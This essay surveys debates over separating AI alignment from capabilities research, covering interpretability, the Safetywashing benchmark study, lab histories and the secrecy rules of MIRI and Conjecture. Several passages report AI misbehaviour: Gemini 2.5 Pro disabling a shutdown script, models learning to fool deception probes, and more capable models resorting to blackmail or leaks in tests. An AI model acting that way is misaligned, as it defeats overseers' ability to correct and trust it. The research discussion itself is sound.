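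The main objection was that a targeted project can solve only the problem it targets. General research is more likely to help with dangers nobody has thought of, which may be the worst ones. But it's debatable how often interpretability has found anything unanticipated. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that researchers mostly use it to explain phenomena they have already discovered by other means. With induction heads, ordinary measurements during training were enough to show that the ability to copy sequences appeared suddenly.

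Google DeepMind's experience supports both sides. Two researchers whom Nanda's team supervised were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up when, by chance, they found internal signals that seemed to show whether a model had information about a given person or thing. By adjusting these signals, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say it didn't know when it could have answered. However, when the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they only had to read its written reasoning to find that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

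The team has since moved towards targeted work, citing slow progress rather than the risk of advancing capabilities. It gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now recommends starting from a safety goal and finding a measurable task that stands in for it. It still welcomes curiosity-driven projects, but advises researchers to stop after about two weeks to check whether they have learned anything testable. One critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the same open-ended curiosity had driven AI progress and got humanity into its current mess.

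Some researchers still hope to understand networks fully. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field is still finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of what networks do. If Gao is right, researchers will again face the question of what happens when interpretability works. But if full understanding is out of reach, the tool that Bushnaq both wanted and feared will not exist in time to help or harm, and what matters is which partial methods people choose to develop.

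### What the field rewards

Those choices depend on what earns researchers money and respect. In 2023 Nanda cared more about these incentives than about rules for publication. He wanted a large field that valued rigorous understanding, and said he would be sad if its members gained status by making models better. In August 2025 Potts advised something close to the opposite. To win over sceptics, he wanted the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to diversify away from AI safety. He thought the best techniques tend to be directly useful for improving models. Potts may well be right about how to attract talented colleagues, but people who join to improve models will choose projects that do less for safety relative to how much they speed up AI.

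Goodfire, a company founded to do interpretability research, raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. At the same time it announced Intentional Design, a research programme to shape what models learn rather than only analyse them after training. Critics feared that Goodfire would sell these methods to the leading AI companies. Nanda doubted that it planned to, partly because those companies could work out the methods themselves.

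Nanda has changed his mind about a lot since 2023. He told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 podcast interview that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. In 2023 he did not want a field whose goal was "to make a number go up", but his team now advises researchers to measure their progress on concrete safety tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) calls this approach "quietly broken".

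Nanda has also become more relaxed about capabilities work, at least in one area. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends experiments that, for instance, reward a model when a probe finds no sign of deception. Many safety researchers oppose such experiments because a model might learn to fool the probe, as Hobbhahn and Chan had feared. Nanda replied that nobody knows how often this happens and it probably depends on the method. If developers keep the probe fixed during training, they can probably train a new one afterwards that works, but if they retrain it every hundred steps, they may end up with a model that no probe can read.

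He also argued that even pure capabilities research on these methods would teach people something about safety, and he suspected that it would do less damage to the tools for checking models than safety work would. A developer who uses a model's internals to make it write tidier code has no reason to touch the signals that reveal a lie, whereas one who trains against a lie detector puts pressure on those signals. Capabilities research could still bring powerful AI closer, which was the original objection.

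Nanda saw little immediate danger because he thought leading companies would find it very awkward to fit these methods into their training systems. When a commenter questioned this, he conceded that the simplest version, adding a probe's score to the reward, would be only "fairly annoying". Someone replied that the engineering would take a few days at most. Another critic expected companies to adopt anything that seemed to work unless somebody first proved that it taught models to hide their behaviour. If those two are right, companies may use a method in leading models very soon after it is published.

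## Whether alignment research can be told apart from capabilities research

Most of the advice so far assumes that people can tell whether a project is alignment research, capabilities research or both. They usually judge by the researchers' goals, the subject they worked on, or the work's effect on AI systems. WebGPT, the OpenAI model that could browse the web, is hard to classify by any of these tests. A model that can look up information may fabricate less, which is a safety goal, but it will also be more useful for almost any task that involves facts.

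### Intentions and topics

Some of the people who built WebGPT meant it to help alignment. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the argument that it would help apparently persuaded the alignment-minded researchers Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders to join. Leo Gao, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team but did not work on WebGPT, recalls arguing with everyone involved that it was obviously not a good way to help. If intention decides what counts as alignment research, the same code could be alignment research for one contributor and product development for another.

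Researchers' intentions determine whether a speed-up was a side effect, and they help predict what those researchers will do next. But outsiders can't check intentions, and a competitor who reads a paper gets the same benefit whatever the researchers intended. It is also easy to assume someone's intentions from their reputation. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain in *Safetywashing* that work by safety teams and famous safety researchers counts as safety research by default, even when it would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper under different names.

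Research can be sorted by topic without knowing the researchers' intentions. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* (the symbol means "overlap") defines capabilities work as expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and consistent with human values. It then lists 14 areas that belong to both, including interpretability, evaluation, RLHF and methods for better reasoning. WebGPT fits under another of these areas, factual accuracy, where the listed questions include how tools could improve it. If that list is about right, sorting by topic can't separate alignment from capabilities work for most of the research that people argue about.

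### Measuring the effect

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has long favoured judging research by its results. He and Mantas Mazeika urged researchers to make AI systems safer than general progress would make them anyway. By this rule, a method does not count as safety progress if it makes a model more truthful only by making it better at everything. They had little data to apply the rule with, so in 2024 they and others tested which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability.

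They did this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and all the tests had the same spread.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that best separated the models from one another, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value on it was its capabilities score. The scores ran from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
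3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The last step uses Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. If one order is the exact reverse of the other, it is −100%.

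The results varied enormously:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 79% |
| People's votes between two chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
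| Fairness in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Refusing requests disguised to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between two ordinary capabilities tests, which was 67.5%. A stricter comparison uses the correlation between an ordinary test and the capabilities score itself. That score accounts for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, so the typical correlation is about the square root of 0.71, or 84%. By that standard, TruthfulQA was effectively another capabilities test, but Chatbot Arena also measured something else.

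"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model, then present the gain in capabilities as a gain in safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

The results also count against sorting by topic. Among tests of resistance to hostile inputs, an older one, ANLI, had a correlation of 82%, while the jailbreak tests all had negative correlations. Even the choice of formula mattered. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one measure of error had a correlation of 20% with accuracy, and another, the Brier score, had 96%.

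The Brier score adds two quantities together. In a simplified case where a model always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

and lower is better. A model that says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.25. One that says 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.098. The second model wins because it knows more, which is why the Brier score rewards capability when people use it to compare different models.

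### What a correlation leaves out

Truthfulness and capability may rise together from model to model even if a particular method improves only one of them, just as foot size and reading ability rise together as children grow up. Measuring the effect of WebGPT's browsing would require testing the same model with and without it, on both truthfulness and capability. Ren and colleagues considered a norm of holding the model constant in this way, but thought that later researchers would ignore it once a benchmark became popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a correlation across models still doesn't measure what a method does.

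A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the team pointed out, because a test that measured nothing would have one too. The strongly negative result for WMDP follows almost by definition, because the benchmark measures dangerous knowledge and counts a high score as unsafe.

Benchmark scores also can't show what other people learn from a piece of research, and this gap matters more for decisions about publication. The study didn't cover interpretability. The work on induction heads didn't raise any model's score, but it helped designers build new models. WebGPT's biggest effect on capabilities probably came through its successor, ChatGPT, and no test of WebGPT in 2021 would have revealed that. Measured effect is the most objective of the three criteria, but the most important effects may appear only after publication.

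### Newer measurements

The models in that study are now very old. More recent tests, which often measure behavior instead of knowledge, mostly find weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between avoiding them and a model's Chatbot Arena rating. This fits a distinction Ren and colleagues tentatively drew between knowing what is ethical, which improves with general ability, and being disposed to do it.

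Some newer results also show how fragile such correlations are. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model's general knowledge score was higher, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03. The apparent link came from stable differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes besides ability.

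Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models tested, but at only 0.16 in twenty. When the team scored the same answers by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with usable results. In a separate test that used fictional workplaces, models with more general knowledge were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks (the correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44).

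Safety may not be a single thing that can be compared with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that tests labelled with the same capability rank models in similar orders, while tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often rank them differently from other tests of the same kind. A concept like bias may have several parts, so the researchers don't attribute the disagreement to poor design. Anyone who applies Hendrycks's rule therefore has to choose which kind of safety to measure, and a project that passes on one may fail on another.

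### When alignment pays for itself

Hendrycks's rule counts against methods that improve safety and capability together. Some people who want more alignment research welcome these methods, which have a "negative alignment tax." Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better, and presumably would not have adopted a costly method. Advocates compare alignment to solar power, which spread because it became cheap, not because buyers worried about the climate. If alignment methods also make models more reliable, governments can support them without persuading anyone that AI might cause a catastrophe.

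In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on a similar mechanism, a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt safety methods Anthropic has published and copy practices that attract good staff. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Companies will look for profitable alignment methods even if safety researchers don't. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed judging a company's alignment research by two questions instead of asking whether it is "real". Could the work reduce the risk of human extinction, allowing for any harm from faster progress? And do markets, governments and the pursuit of status reward it too little? WebGPT does badly on the second question, since any company selling a chatbot would want the chatbot to look things up. The test is useful because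 it concerns what one more researcher would add. Applying it still requires a guess about what other companies would have done, and Christiano and Habryka could not agree on that guess for RLHF.

A commenter on *What just happened?* took this reasoning further, arguing that companies will fix visible problems anyway, so solving them early gains nothing and brings the harder, hidden problems closer. The commenter therefore assumed by default that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless". Someone replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to stop until it is solved, so early work can still matter because time may run out. Both agreed that one more researcher makes the most difference on the less visible problems.

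If governments subsidized alignment research, companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their ordinary research as alignment research. Officials would still have to tell the two apart, using the same criteria that researchers find so hard to apply.

### Ngo's history of three companies

Ngo thinks people should stop trying to save the distinction between alignment and capabilities research. He supports this in an August 2026 essay with a history of how alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used the distinction. He blames its decline on what he calls pragmatic alignment, a habit of accepting almost any argument that a project will have good consequences and almost never accusing anyone of misusing such arguments.

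Ngo says that people at OpenAI justified RLHF as a step towards better supervision, and larger models as a step towards better RLHF. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. This reasoning therefore led to a very large capabilities project with an alignment purpose. Ngo can find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and without any, Christiano's reputation for careful thought made the company's whole strategy look sounder. Ngo says that he did no better. He once downvoted a post on this subject, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

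DeepMind's leaders expected general intelligence to come from agents that learned by acting in a real or simulated world. One team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other. The company paid little attention to the first GPT models until Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Some people defended this approach because, they said, language models were less dangerous than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, since alignment researchers at all three companies went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference is weak, because someone could reasonably believe that a model trained mostly on human text, with some reinforcement learning at the end, is safer than an agent that learns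 everything from rewards.

In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general-purpose language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo points out that the company was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one more helpful, honest and harmless. In his view, work on helpfulness merged alignment with capabilities research, and work on harmlessness merged alignment with control over what models say about politics. As evidence, he cites a list of six kinds of harm in a later Anthropic paper. He considers three of them ideological, including reinforcing social biases. He makes an exception for some of Anthropic's early science, especially its interpretability research.

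Ngo originally wrote that Amodei would not hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size and helped convince academics that AGI was plausible. Ngo withdrew the claim after one reader pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

Ngo objects to people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls pessimization. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he argues that nobody should trust such people with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them to account. One commenter thought that sincere disagreement explained more than self-deception did, since somebody who expects AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment research will worry less about side effects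 on capabilities now. Ngo's evidence can't rule this out, because an honestly mistaken researcher would have published the same papers as one who was rationalising.

### What he would use instead

Ngo suggests judging research by whether it aims at deep scientific understanding and whether the people doing it have integrity. He offers several rules for recognising integrity:

- Treat a clever argument that a harmful-looking project will help on balance like an offer to invest your money in a bubble and sell before it bursts.
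- Choose as if you were deciding for many people besides yourself, because others will copy you or reason as you do.
- State publicly which beliefs your decision depends on, and say so when they turn out to be wrong.
- Be willing at times to give up money, prestige or power. He praises MIRI for keeping its research private, and the pseudonymous researcher Janus for not publicising a way of getting models to reason step by step more than a year before it became widely known.

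Ngo offers the second rule as an answer to the excuse, common among RLHF's developers, that someone else would do the work anyway. But the rule conflicts with the usual advice to ask what difference one's own work makes, and he accepts that people who follow it will sometimes leave "some value on the table".

Deep understanding is an odd goal to recommend to anyone worried about side effects, because Bushnaq expected this kind of research to improve capabilities most, and designers used the work on induction heads, which Ngo admires. Ngo seems comfortable with this. In the comments he welcomes research on double descent, a surprising pattern in how networks' errors change as they grow, while acknowledging that it is much more relevant to capabilities. His remedy may improve the science and make researchers more trustworthy, but they would still need a way to decide which results to keep private.

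### A request for an accounting

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), gave the most substantial reply. He accepted much of the history. He said he was following a policy like Christiano's, and that if it had made things worse, he should change it instead of arguing that this time would be different. But he thought Ngo had shown only the downsides.

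Marks thinks it is basically inevitable that alignment progress makes AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He therefore thinks that listing examples of this settles little, and he asked Ngo to weigh them against three ways in which current systems could have been worse. These systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in roughly readable language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks without checkable answers, including investigating how AI systems behave. Marks thinks building AI from language models had a lot to do with all three.

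He also defended doing RLHF before debate. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the improvement came from the debating or just from the human ratings. This is a sound reason for somebody to try RLHF first, but it doesn't explain why a company had to develop it enough to put in a product.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of that down to luck. He declined to do the accounting because, he said, it would depend on alternative histories that nobody can evaluate reliably. He compared the field to people who foresaw the First World War, set out to prevent it, and ended up designing more accurate weapons because these would kill fewer civilians. Marks himself had offered the weapons engineers as a closer match to his own position than someone trying to help one side win.

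Ngo wants people to assume that any appeal to such alternative histories is rationalisation, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter objected that this would stop a lot of useful work, and that there is no good alternative to trying to reason about consequences. Ngo's scepticism also limits his own case. If nobody can tell whether the benefits outweighed the harm, his historical account gives people reason to distrust certain arguments, but it can't show that the research should not have happened.

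Marks said he asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his work. If so, he takes that as good evidence that he isn't mainly helping Anthropic to win. He admitted that he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too routine to write up, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about competition. When alignment research is also product research, a company may keep it secret for commercial reasons before anyone considers whether it is dangerous.

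### AI systems as alignment researchers

The distinction is even harder to apply when AI systems do the research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

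Automating alignment research is clearly alignment research by topic, but an agent that can propose a change to a model's training, run the experiment and make a measured fault less common can probably also reduce the model's programming errors. Ngo suspects that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gao wished that people would stop trying to make models better at conceptual research so that they can help with alignment, and called the case for doing so very tenuous.

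Marks defends a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. Each generation must not take over or sabotage the work, and must be capable enough to help. Under this plan, even small improvements in today's models matter a great deal. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. Lifland (2026) is also unconvinced. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he writes that his group does not think anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

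A model's uses are easier to separate than its skills. A company can't train an agent that excels only at alignment research, but it can decide which projects the agent works on. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei announced an experiment of this kind, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

To follow this rule, Anthropic has to classify its own projects. Some will be easy to classify, such as a search for a cheaper way to pretrain models, but others could count as either kind of research. Marks gives the example of improving reinforcement learning tasks so that models can't get high scores by cheating, which removes a reason for models to deceive people and also gives the next model better training. Faster software for running experiments could also count as either, because every team would use it. Staff who want the new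 model on the first day have an incentive to describe their projects as safety work. The company needs the same distinction for another of its measures. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

A rough line may be good enough for an experiment, particularly if the person who draws it has no stake in the project. A mistake would also do little harm. If a new model arrived every three months, capabilities researchers would still have the latest one about 85% of the time, and they could use its predecessor while they waited. This also means the wait can't slow them down much. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued, and Lifland's group estimated that the delay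 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

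## Rules for keeping research private: MIRI, Conjecture and others

A team that can't tell whether a result will do more for safety or for capabilities can keep it private until that becomes clearer. MIRI made this its normal practice in November 2018, when it declared most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". In July 2022 Conjecture wrote much more detailed rules for the same purpose.

### MIRI's default

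MIRI now published a result only if it had a reason to, usually a specific benefit it expected for safety, whereas most research institutes publish unless they have a reason not to. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous AI research.

The rule mattered most for a programme that MIRI began in 2017. Its researchers hoped to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, with a kind of optimisation that people could understand and align from the start. MIRI said that the researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, but it did not publish the technical details.

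MIRI used two comparisons to explain why it worried that its research could advance AI capabilities. Interval arithmetic gives every number a lower and an upper bound. Programmers can use it to see how large their errors could be, but it doesn't speed up their calculations, so it is safe to publicise. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. A successful theory of alignment might resemble either one, and MIRI thought it very hard to predict what ideas an insight would lead to five or ten years later.

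MIRI added that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. In 2018 many of its staff thought AGI might be close, but MIRI did not want a policy that was safe only if they were right. People who now expect AGI within a few years therefore have less reason to keep basic theory secret, but as much reason as ever to withhold a technique that developers could use next month.

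MIRI also kept research private to help its researchers think freely, a reason that would apply even if none of their ideas were dangerous. Researchers reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. They said they thought more freely and explored more widely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. This is plausible, but they were judging their own thinking and knew what the retreats were for. MIRI had also helped create the problem by encouraging staff to treat ideas close to alignment as potentially useful for capabilities until somebody proved them harmless.

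Finally, MIRI thought it would make faster progress if it stopped explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, few of whom had found much use for its earlier theories. It expected the policy to speed up its research significantly, despite the loss of feedback, recruits and donations.

One defender of the policy described it as fairly relaxed in practice. If everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without any bureaucracy. But the defender expected many researchers to feel sure, without good evidence, that their work was safe.

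### What became of the private research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was going too slowly. He could not tell whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or relied on a flawed theory. The speed-up that MIRI had predicted from secrecy either did not happen or was too small to save the programme. This does not show that secrecy slowed the work down, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone in public.

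Soares described the failed work only in general terms. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that its published work was unrepresentative. An undated forum post, *a quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI has tried or how it turned out.

MIRI left some work unpublished for reasons other than caution. Some staff had wanted for years to release a document Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, but nobody managed to produce a revision they were happy with. MIRI eventually released it almost unedited. A staff member explained that MIRI was now sharing more of its thinking because it had become less confident about the best way forward and hoped that candid discussion would help.

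In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and regards candid communication as a good default. This is a big change, as MIRI had deliberately given up on outreach. However, the candour mainly concerns its reasons for thinking AI is dangerous, which it can explain without revealing technical results.

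### A private team under Soares

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes how secrecy worked for a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022. The team formed an "info bubble". As Kwa understood it, members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share his.

In practice they found it hard to tell the two apart. The project was meant to teach them how Soares thought, so nearly every idea owed something to him. Before sharing one, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from, and Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his own detailed theories from the team, because he thought the project was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk.

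The team worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Kwa later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that the ideas were useful for capabilities. If they were, he thought they had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if its members talked to lots of people. Multiplying these gives about a 2% chance of harm with secrecy and 7.5% without it, so secrecy removed about five percentage points of risk. Earlier, when he was more confident in the team's methods, he would have put the chance that the ideas were useful at 45%, which raises the reduction to about 16 points.

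The case for secrecy depended heavily on how good the team thought its ideas were. After a year without impressive results, Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. He would have worked openly until the results became impressive, then gone private. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in 2023, found the security requirements basically reasonable.

Soares later said that the team had misunderstood the agreement, which its members had been careful about for much of a year. He said he had made it with only one member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others had made their promises to Hebbar, subject to Hebbar's judgement. He had tried several times to explain this to everyone. Kwa then clarified that Soares had insisted on approving what they shared in only a couple of cases, and that otherwise they had asked him because they wanted his opinion.

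### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture put its rules in writing. It had started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, and it expected some of them to find ways of making AI more capable while studying alignment. The policy applied to employees, interns and collaborators. It covered only information that could directly speed up AGI, so staff could not use it to hide something merely embarrassing. Its aim was to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later policies.

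It gave five examples of things that staff should presume hazardous:

1. Code that trains networks faster.
2. A new technique that trains networks faster.
3. A new theory specific enough to lead to such techniques.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

In the last two cases the technique itself is already public, so the danger is what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

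Every project then got one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a list | They may tell others only what the list says they may |
| Private | Named groups, such as "Conjecture and Redwood" | No papers or forum posts |
| Public | Anyone | Staff should still use discretion |

Conjecture advised staff to avoid the private level where possible, because the boundaries of a group are fuzzy. It preferred to classify whole projects or collections of code rather than individual ideas, since people lose track of which ideas are secret. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless information.

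Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, acted as coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Staff could say only that they were working on something secret. If someone asked directly, they were supposed to say that a policy prevented them from answering. A former MIRI researcher had complained that MIRI discouraged colleagues from even asking each other what they were working on. The researcher thought this concealed only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would not help anyone work out an AI insight. The researcher suggested a rule much like Conjecture's instead.

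Conjecture would immediately fire anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior leaders. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate and explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide instead. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, since people who fear dismissal will not report them.

### One project, from idea to publication

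Suppose a researcher at Conjecture is working on a public project about how networks store facts, and notices that different starting values might halve a network's training time. Under the policy, the researcher tells the project lead or Leahy before anyone else and asks to start a secret project. Leahy has to agree unless he can give a good reason not to.

They work out what the idea covers, what people have written down and who knows about it. They then list those people, who must include Leahy, and anything the group may say more widely. They move their notes to a restricted folder and, from then on, discuss the idea aloud instead of in writing where they can.

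A month later the group wants to bring in a colleague to help. The project leader considers the request, then the researcher tells all the members and gives them a chance to object. Leahy decides if anyone objects. He can also veto the addition when nobody does, but should do so only if he knows something the others don't. Soon afterwards, a stranger at a conference describes nearly the same idea. The researcher may listen but may not share what the group knows, even if the two will never meet again.

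Experiments then show that the trick works only on tiny networks. The members can share it with another alignment group only if they and Leahy all agree to make the project private. To publish it, all the members must agree again and get approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth for this role, but had not confirmed anyone when it posted the policy.

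Under these rules, one person can easily make research secret, but lifting the secrecy takes the whole group and several outsiders. That makes sense if wrongly publishing research does far more harm than wrongly keeping it secret.

### The odds that thirty people keep a secret

Conjecture used a short calculation to explain why even its own staff should not know everything. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, and people behave independently, then n people all do so with probability pⁿ. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people. The others follow from the same formula:

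| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | 3 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |

Colleagues do not behave independently, because they share the same training, gossip and management. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with each person keeping secrets 99% of the time, or careless, with each doing so 91% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep quiet is 40%, halfway between 74% for a careful company and 6% for a careless one. If people behaved independently, it would be 21%. If they either all kept quiet or all talked, with the same 95% average, it would be 95%.

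People's behaviour could also be linked in a way that makes a leak more likely, for instance if leaks tend to come from one person at a time. This would make little difference to Conjecture's figure for its most reliable staff. If each of 30 people has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks can't exceed 30%, so the chance that nobody leaks is at least 70%, compared with 74% if people are independent.

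Its advice still holds, because telling one more person never makes a secret safer. But telling fewer people helps a lot if leaks come from individual carelessness, and only a little if they come from a shared weakness, such as a badly protected folder.

The calculation leaves out time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a year, the chance that 30 people all do so for five years is only 22%. It also counts all leaks equally, although a remark to a spouse is much less likely than a public post to reach a rival developer. Conjecture still warned staff not to confide in romantic partners, because everyone would then have to trust everyone else's partner.

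### What critics wanted changed

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who expected outside approval to take months rather than the days Conjecture expected. The commenter suggested making the outsiders promise to vote within a month. Leahy could also become a bottleneck, the commenter wrote, so he should answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, respond to requests to add someone to a secret one within two days, and give an opinion on changing a project's level within five working days. Without deadlines, the commenter argued, teams would put off consulting people who could have helped them.

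The same commenter thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, because he could not talk the whole situation through with anyone. The commenter suggested telling a second person everything. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, if each person is 99% reliable, this would lower the chance of keeping the secrets only from 99% to 98%.

Another reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people know it, since all of them have to agree, and wanted the number of votes needed to grow more slowly than the group. If each member would independently agree to release a harmless result with probability 95%, a group of three would release it 86% of the time and a group of 30 only 21% of the time. But a secret known to 30 people is more likely to have leaked already, so keeping it officially secret does less good.

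A more basic complaint was that Conjecture had described a procedure but, apart from the five examples, had not said how to decide what was hazardous. It left that to the project leads and the coordinator. Its guidance was also inconsistent. Conjecture told staff to start any project as secret if it could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities, but elsewhere allowed them to discuss an idea freely if it would help alignment and had only a small chance of helping capabilities. The first standard would make almost any interpretability project secret, including many that the second would not. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

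### What happened at Conjecture

Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* that the policy was binding on all staff. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. This was a setback because the policy was partly meant to let organisations trust each other with secrets under shared rules. Leahy, Black and colleagues did not report how many projects they had kept secret, whether anything had leaked or whether approvals had been slow, so outsiders could learn little from the trial.

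They thought most of their research had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders, and resolved to publish more quickly even if some of it was "stupid". Hazardous information would remain an exception.

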